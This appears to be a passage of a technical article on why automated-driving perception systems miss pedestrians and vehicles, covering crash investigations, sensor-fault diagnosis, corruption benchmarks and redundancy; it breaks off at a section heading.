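The dummy wore white clothes, plain black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or strips three centimetres wide. The lighting at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux, and the US government recommends 20. The cars used low beams, except in a few runs with high beams and a dummy in plain black. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53.

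IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact. With low beams, the Honda and the Mazda slowed by these amounts:

| Car and lighting | Black | Jacket | Strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
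| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, in which the dummy wore strips.

On the unlit road, the Honda did not slow for any of the four outfits, so this row shows nothing about the effect of the strips. The Mazda's results at 20 lux are the most informative. The Mazda slowed by 84% when the dummy wore plain black, but did not slow when the same clothes had strips.

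Misreading is the likelier explanation, though the reflective strips could have degraded the image. They send the headlamps' light back towards the car, and a very bright patch can saturate the sensor or make the camera shorten its exposure until black cloth disappears. But at 15 metres, a strip three centimetres wide covers only about two pixels in a camera with 1,000 pixels per radian, which is probably too little to change the exposure of the whole image. The cloth between the strips should have looked much as it would without them, and the strips add a moving outline that drivers recognise as a person.

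Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the dummy as separate segments instead of a whole human form, but conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle. In the IIHS release, Kidd says that the strips "probably confounded their sensors", which, taken literally, places the error in the sensors instead of the software. The Subaru's success shows that the scene gave off enough light for its camera, but the other cars' cameras may have captured less. The tests also measured braking, not detection, so a car may have detected the dummy without braking. The Honda's and Mazda's camera images and detector output would resolve most of this uncertainty.

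Each combination had only a few runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Later tests by the American Automobile Association also gave mixed results. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### The white trailer near Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of its trailer at 119 km/h. Neither the Tesla nor its driver braked before the impact, which sheared off the car's roof and killed him.

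In a statement reproduced by Traffic Technology Today, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". If the trailer and the sky were equally bright, the pixels would not show the boundary between them. The cause would then be an insufficient record, since the camera was working properly and the weather was ordinary. No images exist that could confirm this. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that the pictures on the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

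The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told the NTSB that glare was not a problem. This rules out glare blinding the camera but not low contrast, because sun from behind the car lights up the side of the trailer facing it. Still, the wheels and the shadow under the trailer must have been much darker than the sky, and the whole lorry was 22 metres long. It should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.

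NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) offers a simpler explanation for the camera's part. The classifier relied on a large set of pictures of vehicles from behind, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target for it. On a test track, NHTSA drove a Model S and a comparable Mercedes towards artificial vehicles. Both cars avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a target that crossed its path. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing vehicles in models up to 2016.

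The radar probably did receive an echo, since a trailer is a large metal object. But the trailer was moving almost at right angles to the car, so its echo had about the same frequency shift as an echo from a road sign or a bridge. Radar software commonly ignores such echoes so that the car doesn't brake for every sign above the road. The news report *Tesla driver killed in crash with Autopilot active, NHTSA investigating* quotes Musk as saying that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign". NHTSA adds that the radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car.

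Automatic braking required camera and radar to agree. Autopilot could also brake for an object the camera detected but could not classify, if the radar detected it too. The car's data contain no sign that the system identified the lorry at all.

The camera error was probably a misreading, though no one can prove it without images. The radar error is harder to classify. If the radar measured height too coarsely to distinguish a trailer from an overhead sign, its data alone were insufficient. If successive echoes did show the difference, the software misread them. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to" identify a crossing truck, and NHTSA found no defect. These findings concern what Tesla built the system to do, so they don't settle whether it misread its input, which depends only on what the sensors recorded.

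A crash in Delray Beach, Florida, makes the bright sky look less important, because it happened in the dark. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of a crossing trailer at 111 km/h. It was 6:17 a.m., a few minutes before civil twilight began, and the road had no street lamps. Again the car gave no collision warning and did not brake. This time the forward video survived. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, investigators used it to estimate the truck's speed at 18 km/h, so the truck must have been discernible in at least some of the images. The comparison is imperfect because the two cars were of different generations and darkness brings problems of its own.

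### Fog that people can see through

Suppose ten people look at a foggy image and all point to the same pedestrian, but the network detects no one. The network would have detected her in clear air, so the fog contributed to the error. But if the people relied only on the image, it must have contained enough evidence to detect her, and the error is a misreading. In ISO 21448 terms, the fog is the triggering condition and the network's weakness on foggy images is the functional insufficiency.

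Asking people to find an object the network missed helps identify the cause only if they see the same image the network received. Many systems shrink the image first to save computing time. If software reduces a picture from 1,920 pixels across to 640, a pedestrian 12 pixels wide becomes 4 pixels wide, which may be enough to detect her in clear air but not in fog. People looking at the full-size picture could then find her even though the network's version no longer had enough detail. That would be degraded sensing, and developers could remedy it by giving the network a larger image.

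### A road painted on a wall

Suppose someone paints a realistic picture of the road ahead on a wall that blocks the road. From exactly the right spot, the paint could send the camera the same pattern of light as an open road. A single image from that spot would be an insufficient record because it does not show whether the road continues, even though the camera works properly and the weather is fine. Because painted walls are very rare, an ideal observer would wrongly answer "road".

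A moving car records more than one image. Suppose the wall is 50 metres away and the picture painted on it includes a lorry 2.5 metres wide that appears to be 150 metres away. In a camera with 1,000 pixels per radian, the lorry is 16.7 pixels wide. After the car has driven 10 metres, a real, stationary lorry would be 17.9 pixels wide, but the painted one would be 20.8 because the wall is now only 40 metres away. At 50 km/h the car covers those 10 metres in 0.7 seconds and then needs about 12 metres to brake at 8 m/s², so it could still stop well short of the wall.

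If the network receives the whole image sequence and still drives on, it has probably misread it. A network that processes each image separately never receives the evidence of growth, so its error comes from insufficient input. The same error at the same wall can therefore have different causes in two cars with identical cameras. Two side-by-side cameras or a lidar would also reveal the flat surface at close range.

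### A tiny deliberate change

An attacker can change an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, yet switch a network's answer from "pedestrian" to "background". Such an image is called an adversarial example. The change works because the network adds up contributions from many pixels. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each weighted by +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every pixel by two brightness levels in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 200. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only 0.01 × 2 × √10,000 = 2. Real networks are far more complicated, but similar sums occur inside them.

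If an attacker alters an image before it reaches the network, and the network misses a pedestrian who is as visible as before, the error is normally a misreading, because an ideal observer would still report her. If the attacker replaces the image with one of an empty road, the information is gone and the error is degraded sensing. A sticker on a road sign alters the scene itself, and the camera records it faithfully. If the sign is still legible, a network that takes it for another sign has misread it.

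Assigning a cause to an error does not establish who is responsible for it. If someone broke into the link between the camera and the computer, the remedy includes securing that link as well as making the network more robust.

### Five ways to find the cause after an event

Investigators can test whether the sensor record held evidence of the object by showing the record to human reviewers. The reviewers should see only what the network received, at the same resolution, up to the last moment when braking would have helped. They should not know that a crash followed, because people told to look for a white lorry find one more easily. Some clips must show similar scenes without the object. If 17 of 20 reviewers report a lorry in the crash clip, and only 1 of 20 reports one in a matching clip of an empty road, the record very probably held the evidence. The result can mislead if the reviewers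 know the road, or if the stored video is clearer or more compressed than the network's input. When reviewers find nothing, the cause remains open, especially with radar data and lidar point clouds, which people read poorly.

Investigators can also try to restore the image with haze-removal software, which estimates the scattered light, subtracts it and increases the remaining contrast. If the unchanged network then finds the lorry, the foggy image must have contained evidence of it, because processing an image cannot add information about the street. This reasoning doesn't hold for restoration programs trained on photographs, because they fill gaps with whatever usually belongs there and could insert a lorry or erase one. Running the same program on foggy images of empty roads would show whether it invents vehicles.

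A separate experiment is to replace the foggy image with a clear picture of the same scene. If the network then gives the right answer, the fog made a difference, but it may have removed the evidence or only made it unfamiliar to the network. Light smoothing can also correct the answer by undoing a deliberate change to an image. The smoothed image contains no more information about the scene than the altered one, so this correction doesn't show that the sensor data were to blame.

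Investigators can also run another model on the same record. If it finds the object, and does not report objects in similar empty scenes, the first network misread the record. Investigators should choose the model beforehand. If they try 20 models, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false detection at that spot, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A detection also proves nothing if the model was trained on footage of the crash. If every model fails, the record may still show the object, because the models may all share the same gap in their training.

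A reference sensor helps to establish what was in front of the car. At Delray Beach, a security camera on a nearby farm recorded the truck and the Tesla. Such a recording shows what was there, but not whether the car's own camera captured enough to identify it. The best way to check is to compare the car's image with one from a clean camera of the same type in almost the same position. If the truck is clear in the clean camera's image but that area is blank in the car's, degraded sensing is the likely cause. A lidar detection of the truck is little evidence of what the camera captured. The sensors' clocks also need to match, because at 119 km/h the car travels 3.3 metres in a tenth of a second.

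The slowest option is to retrain the network on similar data, such as side views of trailers, without including the event itself. If the retrained network reads the original record correctly, the record contained enough information and the earlier training was at fault. But retraining can also make the network rely on context instead of the image. If nearly every foggy crossing in the new data has a pedestrian on it, the network may report one at every foggy crossing. The test therefore has to include empty crossings, and false alarms must not rise along with correct detections. If the retrained network still misreads the record, the information may be there anyway, because the network may have been too small or the new examples too few.

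### Comparing competing explanations

Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) automate part of this diagnosis in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*. Their method predicts what a robot's perception system would output under each of several possible faults and compares these predictions with its actual output. It runs while the robot is moving and needs no duplicate sensors. They tested it on a simulated spacecraft that uses one camera to find its position relative to an asteroid.

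1. The software reduces the camera data and the spacecraft's motion to six "reliability tests". These measure the number of landmarks in view, how many stay in the same place, the spacecraft's own motion, image sharpness, the movement of landmarks across the image, and the change in estimated position between images. Each result is scaled so that low values are healthy and high values suggest a fault.
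2. The method considers a healthy system and three faults: a fast-moving scene, a damaged sensor, and a view with too little detail.
3. For each fault, it simulates 30 random examples at the spacecraft's current position and orientation. This gives a probability distribution of the results to expect. The simulation imposes the fault deliberately, so the prediction does not depend on the circumstances in which that fault usually occurs. Han and colleagues express this with the "do-operator" from the mathematics of causation.
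4. If the observed results are much more probable under one of the faults than under normal operation, the software raises an alarm.
5. It then updates the weight of each fault by Bayes' rule:

new wᵢ = wᵢ · p(r | fault i) / Σⱼ wⱼ · p(r | fault j)

Here r is the set of observed results. Suppose the three faults start with equal weights, and the probability densities of r under them are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3. Observing r changes the weights to 0.13, 0.67 and 0.20. A second, identical observation changes them to 0.04, 0.88 and 0.08, which makes the damaged sensor by far the most probable cause.

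When the results remain ambiguous, an active version turns the spacecraft to get a more informative view. For each possible manoeuvre u, it calculates

EI(u | fault i) = KL(pᵢ ‖ p₀) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the distribution of results expected under fault i after that manoeuvre, and p₀ is the average distribution for a healthy system. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also measures misreading. The first term is large if the manoeuvre would make the fault stand out from normal operation, and the sum is large if it would separate the fault from the others. The software weights these values by the current wᵢ, subtracts a penalty for straying from the planned path, and searches for the manoeuvre with the highest total.

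Han and colleagues simulated a camera spinning about its viewing axis, a broken lens that filled part of the image with random values, and a flight past a poorly visible region. Every method, including a simple set of fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the active version, which chose its manoeuvres, identified all three faults when they were mild. The passive version missed the spinning camera, the thresholds depended too much on the view, and random manoeuvres worked worse than chosen ones.

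The method suits accident analysis in one respect, because it involves working out what each explanation would predict rather than stopping at the first abnormal measurement. But an investigator working from recorded data cannot move the car to get a better view, so only the passive version applies. Han and colleagues intend the method to cover network misclassifications too, but they simulated only three faults, all involving the sensor or the viewing conditions. A sharp image of the man with the plywood would probably pass all six tests.

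The weights always add up to one, as softmax outputs do, so a cause missing from the list raises the weight of whichever listed fault resembles it most. Han and colleagues also assume that only one fault is present at a time, which excludes events with two causes.

### Events with both causes

Degraded sensing and misreading can both contribute to one missed pedestrian. Two questions help to sort out how. Would an ideal observer have been right with the actual record? Would the network have been right with a normal one? If a normal record would have contained the answer, there are four possibilities:

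| | Network right with a normal record | Network wrong with a normal record |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideal observer right with the actual record** | Misreading triggered by degradation | Misreading alone |
| **Ideal observer wrong with the actual record** | Degraded sensing alone | Degraded sensing, with a misreading behind it |

The foggy image that people can read belongs in the upper left cell, because either clear air or a better network would have prevented the error. In the lower right cell, neither change alone is enough. If mud covers the lens while the man with the plywood is crossing, the record is degraded, but the network would miss him even with a clean lens. Investigators who attribute the error only to the mud will leave the network's weakness uncorrected.

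A crash can also involve several errors, such as a detector missing a car in the glare and a monitor failing to detect the glare. A report should therefore answer the two questions separately for each sensor and each important moment, give the evidence for each answer, and allow "undetermined". For Williston, it would list the camera's error as a probable misreading, unconfirmed because no images survive, and the radar's error as undetermined. The rule that both sensors had to agree belongs under system design. The NTSB's probable cause, the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, concerns the crash as a whole.

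Reporting that fog was, say, 60% responsible for a single miss would be a mistake. Suppose investigators examine 100 misses in fog. Clear air alone would have prevented 70 of them, and a perfect reading of the foggy images would have prevented 50. These counts total more than 100 because either change alone would have prevented 40 of the misses. Only clear air would have prevented another 30, only a perfect reading would have prevented 10, and preventing the last 20 would have required both.

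## Testing for each kind of error

An investigator has to explain one event, but a developer can stage thousands and choose what differs between them. Testers look for errors from degraded sensing by making the sensor record worse while keeping the scene the same, and for misreadings by changing the scene while keeping the record good.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) breaks any perception test into three questions: when the output is good enough, which scenes to test, and how to obtain the correct answers for comparison. The review found no common method for such tests on real roads, and the standards it covered leave most of the details to manufacturers. UL 4600, a voluntary industry standard for autonomous products, does call for the rates of missed and false detections, but both rates depend heavily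 on which scenes the manufacturer picks.

### Corruption benchmarks

The easiest way to get degraded input for a test is to damage clean input with software. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and other damage to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each kind comes in five fixed strengths, and many later benchmarks copied this design.

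ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five fixed strengths, which leaves gaps in the range it tests. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) rated the visual change in each corrupted image from 0 (untouched) to 1 (no visual information left). ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian blur covered 56% of this scale, and those with motion blur covered only 33%. Its images with Gaussian noise covered almost none of the milder half. Two networks scored nearly the same on ImageNet-C's noisy images, but their scores differed when Shen and colleagues sampled the noise more evenly.

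KITTI-C does the same for driving. It takes camera images and lidar scans from KITTI, a set of recordings from German roads, and applies 20 corruptions at five strengths. The detector has to place a three-dimensional box around each car. Its score, average precision (AP), runs from 0 to 100 and averages the detector's precision over different levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a single confidence threshold. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, give results for Focals Conv-F, a detector that combines camera and lidar, with and without "repair modules" that they added to it:

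| Condition | Original detector | With repair modules |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.92 | 86.02 |
| Strong sunlight | 80.04 | 82.39 |
| Fog | 45.08 | 60.26 |
| Rain | 41.99 | 62.17 |
| Snow | 34.56 | 54.70 |
| Average of all 20 corruptions | 73.65 | 77.01 |

The average of 73.65 looks tolerable only because many of the 20 corruptions, such as impulse noise in the lidar data, hardly affect the detector. Benchmarks often express the average as a relative loss, which here is 1 − 73.65/85.92, or 14.3%. Thai and colleagues point out that this figure can also mislead, because a poor score on clean data makes it smaller. A detector that drops from 60 to 57 loses 5% and one that drops from 90 to 81 loses 10%, but the second scores far higher on both clean and corrupted data. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a drop from 74.9 to 68.5 on a similar benchmark, nuScenes-C. Its detector beats an older one in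 rain and sunlight but trails it in snow, which affects both camera and lidar.

The 51 points that Focals Conv-F loses in snow reflect both lost information and extra misreading, so the drop does not measure degraded sensing alone. The repair modules give an idea of how much is misreading. They are small networks that correct the camera and lidar features before the detector uses them. Thai and colleagues trained them on corrupted data and left the rest of the detector unchanged. The modules receive only the current, corrupted record, yet they recover 20 of the 51 points, so the record must have held the information behind most or all of that gain.

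The true share of misreading may be much larger. In the same comparison, another detector, RoboFusion-L, scores 85.29 in simulated snow, less than three points below its clean score. Thai and colleagues caution that published results may use different versions of the corruptions and different evaluation software. If the figures are comparable, though, the simulated snow removes very little of what a detector needs to find a car, and nearly all of Focals Conv-F's loss comes from misreading.

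What such a result can show also depends on the training data. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 86.71 AP for their detector in an example with simulated fog and snow, against 62.58 for an older one. They had pretrained the detector's image network on pictures altered with the same corruptions the benchmark uses. The result can still help show whether the corrupted data contain enough information to detect the cars, but it is little evidence of how the network would perform in weather it wasn't trained on. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) instead trains its network only on clean data, then tests it on unfamiliar corruptions, including snow and fog that affect camera and lidar at once.

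### Injecting sensor faults

These benchmarks mostly cover weather and noise, and rarely include cracked lenses or ageing lasers. In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit that covers such faults with 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. Each routine alters recorded data to imitate the visible symptom of one fault. A tester can remove the lower half of an image, rotate a radar scan slightly or blank out a sector of a point cloud.

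The toolkit inserts faults in bursts of consecutive frames and can keep the frames at the start and end of a recording clean. Most faults come in four severities, and slow ones, such as the ageing of a lidar's laser, can grow from mild to extreme. For every frame, the toolkit logs the fault, the affected part, the severity and the random seed, so that others can reproduce the test exactly. Testers can also use the log to measure how long a monitor takes to detect a fault. If a fault begins at frame 100 and the alarm comes at frame 112, the delay at ten frames a second is 1.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres in that time.

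Some routines have a basis in physics. The one for lidar in fog weakens each echo exponentially with distance and deletes every point beyond the visibility. It defines visibility as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, rather than 5%. With a visibility of 100 metres, an echo from 40 metres keeps 4% of its strength. A real lidar might still detect a reflective road sign at 110 metres, and Possenti and colleagues present the rule only as a simple way to grade severity.

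Most of the other severity settings are rough guesses. "Severe" dirt is worse than "moderate" dirt, but neither corresponds to a known amount of mud, because no one has yet calibrated the settings against damaged sensors. The toolkit also edits finished images, so the camera can't respond to glare by shortening its exposure. Possenti and colleagues want users to treat the results as "sensitivity evidence", not as quantitative safety figures. A test might show that a detector performs worse with condensation than with dead pixels, but it can't predict how many crashes either would cause.

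In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected errors into the information that perception passes to the planner. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with injected errors. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions, delays and errors in direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Errors they call linear drift reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. They deliberately left out the causes of errors, since a gap in the object list affects the planner in the same way whether mud or a poorly trained network produced it. The method can help testers decide which errors to look for first.

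### Real fog and rain

Fog chambers put real droplets between the sensor and the scene. Nozzles fill a closed hall with fog, and an instrument measures how much of a light beam gets through. If 47% of the light crosses 25 metres, the extinction coefficient is 0.03 per metre, and the visibility is about 100 metres by the 5% definition. Testers can record the same dummy at different fog densities. The camera adjusts its exposure as it would on the road, the headlamps light up the fog in front of the camera, and moisture may settle on the lens.

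Such halls are usually shorter than the distances that matter in traffic. Testers can partly make up for this with denser fog, because the remaining contrast depends only on the extinction coefficient multiplied by the distance. A dummy at 20 metres with a visibility of 50 metres has the same contrast as one at 40 metres with a visibility of 100. But the closer dummy appears twice as tall in the image, which makes it easier to detect. A half-size dummy would correct that, but the denser fog would still return stronger false echoes to a lidar.

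It is largely unknown how well synthetic corruption predicts performance in real weather. Possenti and colleagues leave the comparison with real rain and snow to future work. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests indispensable because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. In the earlier experiments with noisy photographs, a network trained on one kind of artificial noise performed close to chance on another, so a network could likewise learn to handle synthetic fog well and still do poorly in real fog.

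Real weather also changes what is in the scene. In rain, people put up umbrellas, cars throw up spray, and headlamps reflect off the road. A filter applied to an image of a dry street would add none of these, even if it reproduced the optical effects of rain perfectly.

Testers could measure the difference between synthetic and real snow by recording a route in clear weather and again in snow, adding synthetic snow to the clear recording, and running the same detectors on both snowy versions. The synthetic test can help a developer choose between detectors if it ranks them in the same order as the real snow test, even if the scores differ. Some of the data for this comparison already exists, because the Boreas recordings, on which Possenti and colleagues demonstrated their toolkit, include real rain and snow.

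### Varying the content in good conditions

A test for misreading starts with images that clearly show the answer, taken in daylight through a clean lens, with objects close enough to cover many pixels. Their content has to vary much more than it does in ordinary traffic, because a random sample of street images consists mostly of upright adults with nothing in their hands. A network can score very well on such a sample without having to recognise a man carrying plywood.

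Testers can't photograph all 40,000 combinations of clothing, carried object, posture and background in the earlier example, but 400 well-chosen images are enough to include every pair, such as each posture with each carried object. Those images would expose a network that misses anyone crouching with a box. They might not include the combination of three needed to expose a network that misses people only when they wear a dark coat while crouching with a box.

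Testers can stage rare scenes with actors and dummies, or search a whole fleet's recordings for them. Simulators and image editing are cheaper, but the network may misread an image because it looks artificial. People should check each image at the resolution the network receives, and move it to a different test if they can't find the object either.

Another approach is to change the image in a way that should not affect the network's answer. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian if her coat turns from blue to red or the image is mirrored. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It needs no labels, because if the network detects the pedestrian before the change but not after, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

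However, two identical answers can both be wrong. A model that ignores the image, as some did in DriveBench, would pass every test of this kind. Testers therefore also need to make changes that should alter the answer. If they remove only the pedestrian from the image, the network should stop reporting her.

### Human performance as a requirement

Corruption tests can also be limited to images that people can still read, so that they test for misreading. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) made this a formal requirement in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*: if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's. They use a scale of visual change like the one described above and define two versions of the requirement.

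- **Correctness-preservation:** the network's accuracy on changed images, up to a visual change of t_c, must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** the network must give the same answer before and after a change at least as often for all changes up to t_p as it does for barely visible ones.

The second needs no labels. It uses images with barely visible changes as the baseline. A network always agrees with itself on two identical images, so using unchanged images would set a standard of 100%, which might be unattainable.

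The limits t_c and t_p come from experiments in which about 2,000 people saw each image for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each and five people per image. They then found the point on the scale where people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For artificial frost, this point was 0.84 for correct answers and 0.91 for unchanged answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures, both limits fell to 0.61, so a limit measured on one set of images does not apply to another.

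None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came very close. With added noise, the accuracy of the widely used network ResNet50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. The drop of 0.45 percentage points had a standard error of 0.61, so it could be due to chance. ResNet50 still failed because passing requires 95% confidence that accuracy does not drop at all, and the upper confidence limit on its drop was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 points. A network that was equally accurate with and without noise would fail this test 95% of the time.

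When the contrast of the tiny pictures changed, one network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3%. People's accuracy did not drop significantly over the same range of contrast, so most of the network's additional errors were probably misreadings.

Shen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Hu's, extended the comparison to 14 corruptions, 16 object categories and 7,718 participants. None of their 21 networks matched human accuracy over the whole scale, and the gap was widest for blur. Brief retraining on about 12,000 images closed part of that gap for one ResNet-50. On images with median blur, an index of how closely it matched people rose from 0.64 to 0.83. The blurred test images already contained the information the network needed to improve.

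Some results went the other way. When Gaussian noise pushed the visual change above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people.

### Crossing content with conditions

A test that varies only the weather, or only the objects, can point to the wrong remedy. Testers can avoid this by combining the two. In the following invented example, people and a model see the same images and have to identify an object in each:

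| Objects and conditions | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear air | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| Rare, clear air | 97% | 70% | 27 |
| Familiar, fog | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| Rare, fog | 60% | 30% | 30 |

In clear air, people identify almost all the rare objects, so the images show them well enough and the 27-point gap is misreading. With familiar objects in fog, the model loses 23 points compared with clear air and people lose 19, so degraded sensing could account for most of the model's loss. The remaining gap of 5 points is misreading.

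Both kinds of error occur with rare objects in fog. If a better sensor produced images as good as those taken in clear air, the model would identify 70% of these objects instead of 30%. If retraining brought the model up to the human level on the foggy images, it would identify 60%. Approaching 97% would take both changes.

The model's 30% is also lower than the separate effects of fog and rarity would predict. Rarity lowers its accuracy by 28 points in clear air, and fog lowers it by 23 points for familiar objects, so one might expect 98 − 28 − 23, or 47%. The same calculation for people gives 99 − 2 − 19, or 78%, but they score 60%. They fall short by 18 points and the model by 17, so the model's shortfall doesn't by itself show that the network has a special weakness for rare objects in fog. A likelier explanation is that identifying a rare object takes fine detail, which fog removes first.

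The gaps are minimums, because the model may be right about some images that people get wrong. Of 100 foggy images of familiar objects, for example, people are right about 80 and the model is wrong about 25. If the model is right only about images that people can read, it has misread 5. But if it is right about all 20 that people can't read, it has misread 25. For rare objects in fog, the range is 30 to 60. Testers should therefore compare the answers image by image, not just the totals.

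Testers also have to deliberately collect images for each row. If 10% of images show fog and 1% show a rare object, a random set of 10,000 will contain only about ten rare objects in fog. The model would score 95.4% on the whole set, and that score would hardly change if the model missed all ten.

Some networks beat people in heavy noise, so human scores are an imperfect stand-in for the ideal observer. If another model identified 90% of the familiar objects in fog, at least 15 of the first model's 25 errors would be misreadings, instead of the 5 estimated from the human score. The human score also depends on how long people may look. A fifth of a second is a fair limit for comparing people with a network that processes each image in one pass, but people who label images can take as long as they need and would probably identify more of the objects.

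Guessing, by contrast, makes people look better at recognising images than they are. If they only have to choose between "car" and "no car", a score of 80% could mean that they recognised 60% of the images and guessed half of the other 40% correctly. With 16 categories, lucky guesses are much rarer.

### Labels decide which errors count

A test can count an error only if the label gives the right answer, and labels can come from several sources. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testers record 100 foggy scenes, each with one dummy at a surveyed position. Annotators who see only the foggy images find 70 of the dummies, and a lidar detects 85. The network finds 60, of which the annotators also found 56 and the lidar also detected 58.

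| Source of the labels | Dummies in the labels | Share found by the network | Correct detections counted as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy image | 70 | 80% | 4 |
| Lidar | 85 | 68% | 2 |
| Surveyed position | 100 | 60% | 0 |

The network's output is the same in all three rows. Labels made from the foggy image omit every dummy that the fog hid from the annotators, so scoring against them leaves out most errors from degraded sensing. It also counts the network's detection of four dummies that the annotators overlooked as errors. Scoring against surveyed positions counts every miss, including those that no network could have avoided. Corruption benchmarks are similar because they use the clean image's labels however much snow the software adds.

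Lidar labels lie somewhere in between and have problems of their own. The lidar sits in a different place from the camera, so it may register someone hidden from the camera behind a van. Fog also weakens the lidar's echoes, so people can be missing from both the image and the labels.

Two sets of labels make it possible to sort the errors. Of the 40 dummies that the network missed, the annotators found 14 in the foggy images, so those 14 misses are misreadings. The other 26 misses may be due to degraded sensing, or the images may contain traces too faint for people to see. The network found four dummies that the annotators missed, which suggests that some foggy images do contain such traces, provided the network doesn't also report dummies in empty foggy scenes.

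No one surveys the position of every pedestrian on public roads. ACDC compensates for this with its paired views. Its annotators also marked unreadable regions as "invalid", so testers can score them separately from readable ones.

ACDC also includes a metric that allows a network to abstain. Where the network's confidence is below a threshold, its answer counts as "invalid", which earns credit in regions the annotators marked as invalid and loses credit in readable ones. The metric compares the overlap of regions for each class, but a simple pixel count shows the effect.

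Suppose 800 of an image's 1,000 pixels are readable and 200 are not. A network that always names a class labels 720 of the readable pixels correctly and guesses 80 of the others correctly from their surroundings, so it scores 80%. A second network does equally well on the readable pixels but answers "invalid" for 150 of the unreadable ones and labels 20 of the remaining 50 correctly, so it scores 89%. If it also rejected 200 readable pixels that it would otherwise have labelled correctly, its score would fall to 69%.

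## What sensor redundancy can and cannot correct

A network that labels an unreadable part of the image "invalid" avoids a wrong guess, but the planner still has no information about whether anyone is standing there. A second channel, either another sensor or another network, might supply it. Engineers call this redundancy. One practitioner interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) describes running several algorithms on several sensors in parallel, so that "it's very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". How unlikely that is depends on what the channels have in common.

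### Three ways to add a channel

The simplest form of redundancy is a second sensor of the same kind. If a stone cracks the left camera's lens, the right camera still delivers a clean image. But low sun can saturate both cameras at once. And if the same network processes both images and misses a man carrying plywood in one, it will probably miss him in the other.

Different kinds of sensors have different weaknesses. Lidar could probably detect the woman the glare hid from the camera, and radar still works in fog that blocks both the camera and lidar. The network that reads the new sensor also learns from a different type of data, so it may be right where the camera's network misreads a clear image.

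Developers can also add a second network that reads the same sensor data. This can correct misreadings but not degraded sensing, because if both networks receive the same white patch, both lack the same information.

*Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) recommends running different types of vision algorithm in parallel. It cautions that the algorithms will probably share a video feed, so the camera may still limit safety. It also says that an algorithm can't serve as a backup for another that uses its output. If a mapping program starts from a network's depth estimates, errors in those estimates can carry over into the map.

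| Added channel | What it can correct | Common causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sensor | Damage or dirt on one sensor | Glare, fog, a firmware bug, the same network |
| Different kind of sensor | Degradation that affects only one kind of sensor, and some misreadings | Heavy snow, a van blocking every sensor's view, calibration, timing, labels, categories |
| Different network, same record | Misreadings by one network | Anything missing from the record, training data, labels, categories |

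### The effect of common causes

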